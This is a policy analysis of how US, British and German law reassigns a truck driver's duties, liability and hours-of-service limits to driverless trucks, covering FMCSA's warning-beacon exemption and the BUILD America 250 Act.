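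| Check the load | Check the fastenings before leaving and, unless the trailer is sealed, again on the way | The workers who load the trailer, then load sensors or staff at a stop |
| Warn other traffic | Switch on the hazard lights and set out triangles or flares | Lights on the truck, or a roadside crew |
| Obey police and inspectors | Pull over, follow directions, show documents | The ADS for signals, remote staff for questions and documents |
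| Help after a crash | Stop, stay at the scene and give reasonable help to anyone hurt | The ADS can stop and remote staff can call an ambulance, but first aid needs somebody at the scene |
| Report a crash | Give contact and insurance details and notify the police | Remote staff and the haulage company |

The driver's duties at the depot are the easiest to reassign. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), the truck inspectors' association, has designed a stricter inspection for automated trucks, and the carrier's own trained staff carry it out before departure. A truck that passes can send the result to roadside inspectors electronically and normally doesn't have to stop for them. This saves time, but it replaces some checks by state officials with checks by the carrier, which has an interest in letting the truck leave.

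First aid is the hardest duty to replace. For the first 20 minutes after a crash on an empty road in West Texas, a truck driver may be the only person who can stop a victim's bleeding. A remote agent can call an ambulance within seconds, when an injured person might be unable to, but cannot press on a wound. Lawmakers can excuse a driverless truck from giving first aid, but they have no one to transfer the duty to.

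Laws written for human drivers can also be hard to apply to driverless vehicles. Texas's 2017 law on automated vehicles made the owner of the driving system the "operator" for traffic offences, which gives the police somebody to hold responsible. But it required "the automated motor vehicle" to carry out a driver's duties after a crash, and a vehicle cannot be fined for failing to do so. According to CVSA's *Letter of Support for BUILD America 250 Act*, a bill before Congress would require drivers operating under an exemption from federal rules to show proof of it when inspected. A driverless truck may well operate under an exemption but would have no driver to show the proof.

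### The warning triangle

Reassigning even a simple duty, such as warning other traffic, can take a long time. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for any reason other than traffic, the driver has 10 minutes to set out three reflective triangles or an equivalent set of flares. On a two-way road, one triangle goes about 10 feet from the truck and the others about 100 feet away in each direction. On a divided highway, they go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. If a bend or hilltop within 500 feet hides the truck, the driver must place a triangle 100 to 500 feet away in that direction.

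Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* calls this a de facto ban. That is a slight exaggeration, because a company could station crews along the road to set out the triangles. But a crew driving at 65 mph can cover less than 11 miles in either direction in 10 minutes, so the 1,000-mile route to Phoenix would need nearly 50 crews on duty day and night.

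In 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which then had a trucking division, asked FMCSA, the federal trucking regulator, to let driverless trucks use flashing amber beacons mounted on the cab. FMCSA can grant an exemption only if the alternative is likely to be at least as safe as following the rule. It refused in December 2024 because, according to its *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), the companies had left the exact design open, wanted the exemption to cover the whole industry, and relied on two limited studies.

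Waymo had paid for a test-track study with 48 drivers. In daylight, all 12 drivers who approached a truck stopped after a curve noticed it if it had triangles, compared with 9 of another 12 if it had beacons. FMCSA called the beacons "significantly worse" in this scenario. If the two devices were equally good, however, all three misses would fall in the beacon group by chance about 11% of the time, so the result suggests that beacons are worse but doesn't prove it.

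Aurora had observed more than 7,000 vehicles passing a stopped truck on a Texas motorway in just over two hours of testing. Slightly more drivers responded to the beacons overall, but fewer did so in five of the eight combinations of road shape and lighting. Neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device, so the drivers may have been reacting to the truck itself. FMCSA was right to refuse on this evidence, because the companies had to show that beacons were as safe and had not.

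### From lawsuit to exemption

Aurora sued, arguing that the refusal "stifles innovation", according to Land Line's *Aurora says DOT has approved its warning device exemption* (2025). FMCSA then granted Aurora a waiver from 10 October 2025, and the company dropped the case. FMCSA's *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc* (2025) limited the waiver to three months. FMCSA renewed it three times, and the last renewal ran until 9 October 2026.

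Land Line's *Driverless trucks seek exemption to avoid regulatory roadblock* (2026) gives Aurora's results for the first three months. Aurora's 34 trucks covered more than 500,000 miles, and their beacons flashed for a total of nearly 10 hours without a fault. By the rule of three, 10 hours is too short to rule out a failure rate as high as about one in every three hours of flashing. Aurora's commercial trucks still had people on board at the start of 2026, so the trial tested the lights more than it tested an empty truck at the roadside.

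FMCSA granted a five-year exemption on 7 October 2026. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*, lists its main conditions:

- The truck must have a Level 4 system and stay within its operational design domain.
- The beacons must be visible from the front and rear.
- They must come on as soon as possible, and no later than five minutes after the truck stops. The ordinary hazard lights must stay on too.
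- The carrier must report any crash that involves required use of the beacons within five calendar days, and report on its operations every year.

Other companies can use the exemption if they notify FMCSA and meet the conditions. Kodiak plans to do so.

### Overturned trucks and failed lights

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small trucking businesses, objected that beacons may not work if a truck is on its side or its lights have failed. FMCSA answered that triangles can fall over too, and that drivers may place them badly or be too badly hurt to place them at all. The agency had no data suggesting that such failures were more common with beacons, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026).

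FMCSA has a point about human drivers, but beacons can start flashing as soon as a truck stops, while a driver has 10 minutes to set out triangles. On a road that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour in one direction, 200 can pass the truck in that time. With beacons, nobody has to walk along the shoulder of a motorway to place triangles.

But a lack of data does not show that beacons are as safe, and the law requires the applicant to show that they are. A gust that knocks over a triangle usually has nothing to do with why the truck stopped, whereas an electrical fault could stop the truck and put out its beacons and hazard lights at the same time. At night, this common-cause failure would leave the truck marked only by its reflectors. The companies told FMCSA in 2023 that two separate power supplies could prevent it, but they submitted no evidence.

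A beacon mounted on the cab also works poorly near bends, which can hide it from approaching drivers. A car travelling at 65 mph needs about 340 feet to stop if its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard. If a truck has stopped 100 feet beyond a blind bend, a driver who first sees the beacon after rounding the bend cannot stop in time. A warning triangle 400 feet behind the truck would give that driver enough room. Developers can reduce this danger by programming trucks to roll past bends before stopping, though a serious fault may force a truck to stop sooner.

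The evidence for triangles is thin as well. After refusing the exemption, FMCSA planned an experiment with 256 drivers to test whether roadside warning devices make a meaningful difference, as FreightWaves' *FMCSA to gauge value of truck roadside warning devices* reported. The crash reports that the exemption requires should help provide the missing evidence, provided carriers also count the stops that end without a crash.

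A cargo-van driver, Kostas Giannoulias, has challenged the earlier waivers in a federal appeals court. He argues that beacons put him at greater risk on the roads he shares with Aurora's trucks. FMCSA replied that this danger was speculative. On 5 October the court refused to suspend the waivers while it considers the case, and the same day Giannoulias asked it to reconsider. He cited internal material that he says came from an Aurora employee.

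### Three ways to assign responsibility

FMCSA took more than three and a half years to settle one of the driver's duties by exemption. A government can instead pass one law naming the companies or people who take over those duties. Britain and Germany have done this, and the BUILD America 250 Act would do part of it in the US.

| | Britain: Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Germany: 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act | US: BUILD America 250 Act |
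|---|---|---|---|
| Main responsibility for the driving | Authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or developer | Manufacturer for the system's design, owner for its operation | Manufacturer |
| Responsibility for a trip with nobody on board | Licensed operator | Owner, through a technical supervisor | Carrier, largely under existing rules |
| Who pays an injured person first | The vehicle's insurer | The owner's insurer | Whoever settles or loses in court |
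| Position in late 2026 | Passed, but the main scheme is not yet in force | In force | Approved only by a House committee |

The differences are clearest when several people contributed to a crash. Suppose a driverless truck stops at night because it cannot identify a shape on the road. Its camera is dirty because the carrier's technician missed an empty washer tank. A remote agent looks at the blurred picture and says the shape is a cardboard box. The system accepts the answer, and the truck drives into a motorcyclist who has fallen off his bike.

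### Britain's authorised entity and licensed operator

The authorised entity has to satisfy the government that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and remains responsible for this once the vehicle is in use. The licensed operator oversees trips and deals with problems such as breakdowns. One company may hold both roles. Regulators will be able to fine either company or withdraw its permission, and withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. The government said in June 2025 that it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

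Under a separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The motorcyclist would not have to prove whether the camera, the software or the agent's answer mattered most.

The truck's insurer could argue that the authorised entity's system should not have relied on such a poor picture, and that the carrier should have filled the tank. The operator would normally be liable for its agent's carelessness because it employs the agent. These companies could spend years arguing over how much each should pay, but the motorcyclist would not have to wait for the outcome.

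### Germany's technical supervisor

The German law requires a *technical supervisor*, a person who can remotely switch off the automated driving function and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch each trip continuously. If the vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must immediately contact any passengers and take steps to protect traffic.

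The vehicle's owner has to maintain it, arrange the supervision and make sure somebody follows the traffic rules that do not concern driving, such as securing the load. A 2022 ordinance also requires a daily check of the brakes, steering, lights, tyres and sensors before the vehicle starts work. Of the three approaches, this is the clearest about a driver's other duties, but the owner still has to work out how to carry out each one.

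The owner is liable for deaths and injuries even if not at fault, up to €10 million per crash, twice the usual limit. The owner's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor. The motorcyclist would therefore claim from the owner's insurer, which could seek a contribution from the manufacturer. The supervisor would be personally liable only for carelessness.

German law also requires the vehicle to reject a manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. This makes it harder for the manufacturer to blame the supervisor alone. But, as with the school bus in Austin, the system may be unable to tell that the supervisor is wrong. A court would probably have to decide whether the system should have stayed where it was.

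### What the American bill would do

The BUILD America 250 Act is a five-year transport bill with the first federal framework for driverless trucks. According to FreightWaves, a freight news site, the manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 truck would take on the human driver's duties for the real-time driving task. This wording does not cover securing a load or giving first aid.

The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a safety standard. Manufacturers would then certify, through a safety case, that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones. Operators would have to report crashes that cause a death or serious injury, involve a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or require a tow. A new committee would advise on matters such as how many trucks one person may handle remotely, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*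 (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Trucks carrying hazardous materials that require warning placards would still need a human operator on board.

The bill would also make cab-mounted beacons a legal warning device and, Reason reports, prevent FMCSA from banning them later. That seems premature, because the five-year exemption is supposed to show whether the beacons work.

Under the bill, people who drive a truck remotely or stand by to take over would need a commercial driver's licence and have to be in the US. Their monitoring time would count as driving time. The bill also covers remote assistants, but FreightWaves reads the licensing rule as applying only to those who "actually perform the driving task".

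On that reading, a company whose staff cannot drive its trucks remotely could argue that the agent who mistook the motorcyclist for a box needed no licence, because he only answered a question. Aurora says its own staff cannot drive its trucks remotely. Congress should settle whether such agents need a licence, because an agent can cause a crash without driving.

**Liability.** The bill would not create a new right to sue, change strict liability or remove existing defences, such as the argument that somebody else was partly to blame. The motorcyclist would have to claim against the manufacturer, the carrier and the agent's employer under state law.

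Suppose a Texas jury awards the motorcyclist $10 million and assigns 40% of the responsibility to the manufacturer, 35% to the carrier and 25% to the agent's employer. In Texas, a defendant generally pays only its own share unless the jury finds it more than 50% responsible. The carrier would owe $3.5 million, but the federal minimum insurance for ordinary freight is $750,000. If the carrier had only the minimum insurance and no assets, the motorcyclist could not collect the remaining $2.75 million. If the jury had assigned 55% of the responsibility to the manufacturer, he could have collected the whole award from it.

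The British and German approach seems better than leaving liability to the courts, since it leaves the dispute over blame to an insurer and still lets the insurer recover money from whoever caused the harm. Leaving liability to the courts has some merit, because Congress cannot predict how every crash will happen and juries already divide blame among several companies. But the injured person must then pay for experts to interpret records that the manufacturer holds. American lawmakers could adopt the British and German approach without deciding in advance how to divide the blame.

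For now, blame is easier to assign because Aurora is a registered motor carrier, develops the driving system and employs the remote staff. If customers such as Charger Logistics own and operate the trucks, an injured person may face several companies that blame one another.

### Where the bill stands

The House transportation committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026. The full House has not passed the bill, despite the headline of Peters and colleagues' article. On 6 November, Davis (2026) wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the House had never debated it and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress in January. Davis works for Transportation for America, a campaign group that wants the bill dropped. He also reported that Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to lead the committee next year, wants to use the bill as a starting point.

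If the bill does not become law before the new Congress begins, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Meanwhile, states continue to write their own rules. An Ohio proposal would require companies to plan for system failures and encounters with police, but it is not expected to advance before the end of the year, according to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?*

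## What could replace the hours-of-service limits

States can write their own rules for driverless trucks, but the limits on interstate truck drivers' hours are federal. A national replacement would have to come from Congress or FMCSA, and neither has adopted one.

### The law for an empty cab

Part 395 limits drivers, so by Sova's explanation it does not stop a truck without one. The US Department of Transportation took the same view in *Automated Vehicles 3.0*, an October 2018 policy document, writing that the federal rules on hours, drug testing, commercial licences and drivers' physical fitness do not apply to a vehicle that needs no human driver. This is an interpretation, which a later administration could change without asking Congress.

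Most long-haul trucks in the US carry an electronic logging device, which is still designed for trucks with a human driver. It starts recording driving time once the truck reaches about 5 mph. If nobody has logged in, the device assigns the time to an "unidentified driver", and the carrier has to explain the entry.

In July 2025 Vince Fong, a Republican congressman from California, introduced a bill to write the exemption into law. The *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would give the Secretary of Transportation until 30 September 2027 to amend the trucking rules. Rules that "reasonably apply only to a human driver", including the hours limits and electronic logs, would no longer apply to a truck running "with an ADS engaged and without a human driver on board".

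The AMERICA DRIVES Act does not define "human driver", so it is unclear whether a truck carrying an observer with a commercial licence would lose its exemption from the hours limits. The bill could also make those limits harder to replace, because it would ban any regulation that "unduly burdens" carriers using automated trucks or discriminates against those trucks. A company could use that clause to challenge a rule requiring an inspection every 15 hours if human-driven trucks did not need one.

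The American Trucking Associations supported the bill, according to FreightWaves' *Fong bill*, while the president of the Teamsters wanted any law on automated vehicles to protect jobs.

It is less clear whether the exemption is in the BUILD America 250 Act, the transport bill that a House committee approved in May 2026. Office of Rep. Vince Fong's *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026) lists an exemption from hours of service among the provisions that passed. The summaries by Peters and colleagues and in Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) don't mention one. Fong's list closely matches descriptions of his original bill, so it may show what he proposed rather than what the committee kept. Peters and colleagues also write that the department could not exempt automated trucks from applicable inspection requirements.

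None of this is law. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) predicts that Congress will extend the existing transport law again and leave a long-term bill to the new Congress, which convenes on 3 January 2027.

FMCSA has been asking for comments on automated trucks since 2018 and planned to publish a proposed rule in August 2026. It had not done so when the Department of Transportation released its automated vehicle strategy on 3 September, according to *What DOT’s Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026). No proposal seems to have appeared by the end of November.

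The planned rule could change requirements for licences, drug testing, operation, equipment, inspection and maintenance. Lockridge says driverless trucks raise questions about hours of service, but she does not include those rules in her list of regulations that FMCSA might amend. The agency says the changes will "recognize the difference between human operators and ADS", as quoted in Overdrive's *DOT clearing way for driverless trucks with wiper, mirror, steering exemptions* (2026). That could mean an exemption alone or a new set of limits for machines.

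Trucks in the EU record their drivers' hours with a *tachograph*, a device into which each driver inserts a personal card. Regulation 165/2014 requires one in vehicles covered by Regulation 561/2006, which depends mainly on the vehicle's weight and use. Neither regulation appears to contain an exemption specifically for driverless trucks, so a driverless truck would probably still need a tachograph, even though it has no driver whose hours could be limited. With no card inserted, the device would record the trip as driving without a valid card. The EU's 2020 amendment required the European Commission to report by the end of 2025 on automated driving, including how to record when a system is active.

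### A plain exemption

The simplest option is to grant an exemption and put nothing in place of the limits. This would settle the legal doubt but control no risk in the machine, so safety would depend on the remaining rules, such as vehicle inspections, recalls and liability for crashes. The exemption is defensible because the hours limits were never meant to prevent brake failures or software faults. But it would remove the stops at which a driver might notice a hot wheel or a loose strap.

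To prove compliance, a carrier would need a record showing that the system was engaged for the whole trip and that nobody was on board to drive. The record would also have to show any change of control, because a person who drives the truck from the motorway to a customer's yard is an ordinary driver for those miles.

A carrier could evade the remaining limits by mislabelling that person. Suppose a driver rides 15 hours from Fort Worth to Phoenix as an "observer" and then drives the last few miles. If the ride counted as duty, he could not lawfully drive because he would be past the 14th hour, but he would appear rested if the carrier recorded him as an off-duty passenger. An exemption should therefore cover only the truck's driverless time and leave the rules for everyone on board unchanged.

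### Limits for remote staff

A second approach keeps the limits but applies them to the people who support the trip. This controls the risk that a tired remote assistant gives a wrong answer or misses a warning, but it doesn't address risks from the vehicle's condition, such as a worn tyre.

The BUILD America 250 Act would count monitoring time as driving time. If the rule covered Aurora's remote specialists, they could monitor trucks for no more than 11 hours of their 12-hour shifts and would need a half-hour break after eight hours. It may not cover them, because the hours limits would apply only to "certain" remote drivers and assistants, according to Sidley. The bill's advisory committee would recommend changes to those limits for remote work.

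Eleven hours is probably too long for someone who watches a screen the whole time. Britain's limits for air traffic controllers are a better model. They require at least 30 minutes of breaks for every two hours of operational duty, which suits a job where attention fades well before the end of a shift. Staff who wait for requests could perhaps work longer between breaks than those who watch continuously.

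A limit on hours also needs a limit on workload, because a carrier could otherwise keep every shift short and give each person twice as many trucks. Records should show when staff logged in, how many vehicles they were responsible for, and when they answered each request. Timesheets alone would not show an hour in which one assistant had to deal with 40 trucks.

Carriers could evade the rule by calling the work "customer support" or by hiring contractors who have a second job. A truck driver's on-duty hours already include paid work for other employers. Remote staff would need a similar rule. Otherwise, someone could finish a night shift in a warehouse and start answering queries from trucks at 6 a.m.

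### Inspection after a set number of hours or miles

Regular inspections catch worn parts, dirty sensors, loose loads and hidden faults in backup systems. They come closest to what people expect of a rest rule, since the truck stops after a set time and someone checks that it is fit to continue.

One starting point is CVSA's enhanced inspection, which the carrier's own staff carry out. These inspectors take a 40-hour course and pass an exam. They check the truck before dispatch and at set intervals during the trip, and it may not leave with a known defect. The truck must also send roadside officers the inspection result and confirmation that its automated driving system is working and within its operational design domain. Officers can still stop the truck if they see an immediate danger.

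In September 2026, Kodiak and PrePass announced a connection for sharing these inspection results. PrePass's service lets approved trucks pass weigh stations without stopping. According to an item published alongside Lockridge's article, enforcement agencies will be able to verify the inspection and decide whether a Kodiak truck may bypass a roadside site.

Aviation already ties maintenance to use. In the US, small aircraft that carry paying passengers generally need an inspection every 100 flight hours as well as once a year. An operator may fly up to 10 hours past the limit to reach a place that can do the inspection, but those hours count towards the next 100. Airlines follow their own approved programmes, which set limits by flight hours, number of flights or calendar time, depending on how each part wears.

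The 10-hour allowance would be useful for trucks too. Without an allowance, a truck delayed by traffic could reach its limit on a motorway and have to stop there, which may be more dangerous than driving another 30 miles to a depot. Deducting the extra time from the next interval would discourage carriers from treating the allowance as part of the normal limit.

An inspection on the way would take much less time than a night's rest. If it took 45 minutes at El Paso, the Phoenix trip would last 15.75 hours instead of 15. A solo driver needs about 25.5 hours, so the driverless truck would keep about 93% of its time advantage. The extra staff would cost money, but the lost time is a poor argument against the inspection.

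The obvious way to cheat is to sign the inspection form without looking at the truck. A record with a time, a location and photographs makes this harder, but state inspectors should also recheck some trucks without warning. In CVSA's annual inspection campaigns, officers typically take about one in five trucks off the road for a serious defect. If inspectors rechecked 100 automated trucks that had just passed and found no such defect, they could be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 3% of trucks that pass have one. Inspectors could also disconnect a lamp or loosen a strap to test whether the carrier's staff notice.

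### Self-tests that force a stop

A truck could instead test itself throughout the trip and stop when it detects a serious fault. This limits how long the truck drives with a known fault and bases stops on its condition rather than the hours since departure. It does not protect against faults that the tests miss.

False alarms limit how strict such a rule can be. Suppose a truck tests itself once a minute for 15 hours, or 900 times, and each test has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm. About 9% of trips would then include a needless stop. A fleet of 200 trucks, each making one trip a day, would make about 17 of these stops daily. To bring the share down to 1%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 90,000 tests.

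The developer could require three failed tests in a row before the truck stops. This would nearly eliminate independent false alarms, but it would delay the response by two minutes, and a truck at 65 mph covers about 2.2 miles in that time. That delay may be acceptable for a sensor that is slowly getting dirty but not for a steering fault. A rule would need to require different responses for different faults, such as an immediate stop, a drive to the next safe exit or a repair before the next trip.

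A company that wants to avoid needless stops also has a reason to weaken the test. It could raise the level at which a fault triggers an alarm, or reclassify a fault as a minor warning. The truck's log should therefore record every test result, the alarm threshold at the time and the time from alarm to stop, and the company should not be able to edit the log. An independent inspector could then compare the log with the faults technicians find, and occasionally unplug a sensor to check that the truck responds.

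### Limits tied to conditions and proven trip length

Aurora already adds weather conditions and routes to its trucks' operational design domain through software releases. A regulator could require such gradual expansion, for example by allowing a new software version to run for nine hours in dry weather and extending the limit as evidence accumulated. This would limit both the risk of using a system beyond the conditions in which it has worked and the damage from a defect in a new version.

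Airlines have followed a similar approach since the 1980s. A twin-engined airliner normally has to stay within about an hour's flight of a suitable airport in case an engine fails. US authorities can extend this to two or three hours for aircraft with reliable engines. As a guide, the engine type should shut down in flight no more than once in 20,000 hours for a two-hour approval and once in 50,000 hours for a three-hour one. Airlines must also meet maintenance and planning requirements.

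Suppose FMCSA lengthened the permitted trip one hour at a time and required evidence that serious events, such as near-crashes, happened in fewer than one in 100 of the new hours. By the rule of three, the carrier would need about 300 trips without such an event for each added hour. Twenty trucks making one trip a day could complete them in 15 days, so going from nine hours to 15 would take at least 90 days.

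A good system would often fail this test. If serious events happened once in 200 hours, half the permitted rate, the chance of 300 event-free trips would be only about 22%. A larger sample that allowed a few events would be fairer but take longer.

Software updates make this harder. Aurora issued four main releases between spring 2025 and February 2026, roughly one every three months. If each release returned the limit to nine hours, a version would reach the 15-hour limit about when the next one replaced it. The developer would have a strong reason to call every change minor, or to delay a useful safety fix. A better rule would reset the limit only when a change affects something tested on the earlier trips, and would let the regulator check the developer's judgement.

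The trip record should include the software version, the forecast at departure, the weather the truck measured and the hours since its last inspection. Otherwise, a carrier could rely on an optimistic forecast or split a 15-hour run into two trips by stopping for two minutes. Only an inspection or another defined check should restart the hour count.

### A driver who sleeps while the system drives

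Some trucks may still need a person to drive in customers' yards or on roads outside the system's operational design domain. If that person could sleep while the system drove on the motorway, the truck could keep moving.

In FreightWaves' *FMCSA sees potential for human-autonomous team driver regulations*, Jeff Loftus, an official in FMCSA's technology division, describes people and automated systems that "switch back and forth" and expects companies to request exemptions from the hours rules.

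The agency has already refused a request that was less ambitious in that drivers would still have had to supervise the truck. Pronto.ai, a developer of driver-assistance systems, asked the agency to let drivers using its Copilot system drive for 13 hours within a 15-hour working day. Pronto also proposed cameras to detect fatigue, a day's training and a function that would gradually stop the truck if the driver became unresponsive.

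In September 2020, FMCSA refused a request to let drivers of autonomous trucks work longer days. According to *FMCSA Denies Request for Longer Workdays for Autonomous-Truck Drivers* (Lockridge, 2020), the agency said it "appears reasonable on the surface" that technology would reduce drivers' workload, but the agency had no data on how the technology affected their fatigue and alertness. Nearly 300 commenters opposed the request and six supported it.

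The refusal seems right, because less work at the wheel can also make a driver drowsy. But it does not settle the case of mixed teams, because Pronto wanted tired people to supervise for longer, whereas a mixed team would let the person stop supervising and sleep. A company would need evidence of how well the person sleeps and how well they drive afterwards.

FMCSA planned a driving-simulator study to provide some of the evidence. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reports that it would recruit about 80 commercial drivers and examine four arrangements:

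- a person in a truck with an automated driving system
- a person in one truck followed by an automated truck
- a person in the cab working with a remote colleague who monitors and controls the truck
- a remote operator working with an automated truck

The study was meant to help FMCSA assess requests for relief from the hours limits, but it has not yet led to a change in them. If the drivers were split equally, each arrangement would have about 20 drivers, enough to detect a large difference in fatigue but not a small one. A simulator also cannot easily reproduce several nights of sleep in a moving truck.

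### When time in a moving cab counts as rest

US and EU law already treat rest in a moving vehicle differently for teams of two drivers. In the US, time in the sleeper berth counts as rest even while a colleague drives. A driver may also count up to three hours in the passenger seat as off duty if those hours come immediately before or after at least seven hours in the berth. In the EU, a driver may take a 45-minute break in a vehicle that a colleague is driving, but may take daily rest in a vehicle only while it is stationary. The EU rule would therefore prevent a team of one person and an automated system from driving through the night, even if the system never needed help.

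The EU has reasons for caution. In the early 2000s, researchers led by Thomas Dingus at Virginia Tech found that team drivers slept less well in a moving truck than in a parked one. Yet the teams had fewer episodes of extreme drowsiness at the wheel than solo drivers, partly because they could change places when one grew tired. A driver teamed with an automated system could hand over the driving only where the system was able to drive.

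The time should count as rest only if the driver has no duty to respond. This rules out Level 3 and any Level 4 operation in which the company expects a sleeping driver to answer alarms. If a fault wakes the driver, the log should include it and the rest period should end, as it would if a human colleague asked for help.

The driver also needs time to wake up. Since grogginess can last up to 35 minutes, at 65 mph the system would have to wake the driver about 38 miles before a planned handover, such as at a known exit. It can't give that warning before a sudden failure, so the truck must be able to stop safely by itself.

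Two pilot programmes for human drivers could affect how mixed teams divide their time. FMCSA published plans for them in October 2026. One would let participating drivers pause the 14-hour working window for up to three hours, and the other would let them divide their rest more evenly. The Trucker's *Rethinking the clock* explains that the second programme would reduce the minimum length of the longer period in the berth from seven hours to five. The agency cited research suggesting that split sleep does not necessarily make drivers more tired than the same amount of unbroken sleep.

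Suppose a driver takes the truck out of Fort Worth for four hours, sleeps for five while it drives itself, drives for an hour around El Paso, and sleeps again for the last five hours to Phoenix. Neither sleep is long enough to count as the main rest period under the ordinary rules, but under the pilot's terms the two would add up to the required 10 hours. The pilot would not show whether people sleep well in a truck that is driving itself, because its participants are ordinary drivers.

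### A truck run and a robotaxi compared

The replacements give different results for a truck on a 15-hour trip and a robotaxi that serves one city day and night. Part 395 does not normally apply to robotaxis, because they are too small, and Sidley writes that the BUILD America 250 Act would also exclude most of them. Some cities limit taxi drivers' hours, but those limits, like the ones in Part 395, apply to a person.

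| Replacement | Truck from Fort Worth to Phoenix | Robotaxi in one city |
|---|---|---|
| Plain exemption | Confirms that the truck may run for 15 hours without a rest stop | Changes almost nothing, since no federal hours limit applies |
| Limits for remote staff | At least one handover during the trip if the same person would otherwise monitor it throughout | More shifts for a shared pool, with no effect on most rides |
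| Inspection every 10 hours in service | A stop at El Paso, about nine hours into the trip | One or more depot visits a day, which the operator could combine with charging |
| Self-tests that force a stop | The truck may have to continue to an exit, so its backups must last longer | A safe kerb is usually closer, but a fault shared across the fleet could block many streets |
| Limits tied to conditions | Trip length matters, and the forecast must cover places hundreds of miles apart | Trip length hardly matters, but one storm or software defect could stop the whole city's service |

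The number of inspections can depend heavily on whether the limit is set in hours or miles. A truck on this route covers 1,000 miles in 15 hours, so a limit of either 15 hours or 1,000 miles would require one inspection per trip. A robotaxi that works 20 hours a day but covers only 150 miles would reach 15 hours in less than a day and 1,000 miles in almost a week. A fleet of 4,000 such cars would need about 5,300 inspections a day under the 15-hour limit and 600 under the 1,000-mile limit.

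No single limit suits every part of a vehicle. Tyres wear with distance and brakes with use, while memory leaks and clock errors depend on how long the computer has been on. A regulator could set separate limits for miles, braking and computer running time, and require sensors to be cleaned when the vehicle detects that they are dirty. A driverless truck and a robotaxi could then follow the same rule but stop for inspection at very different times.
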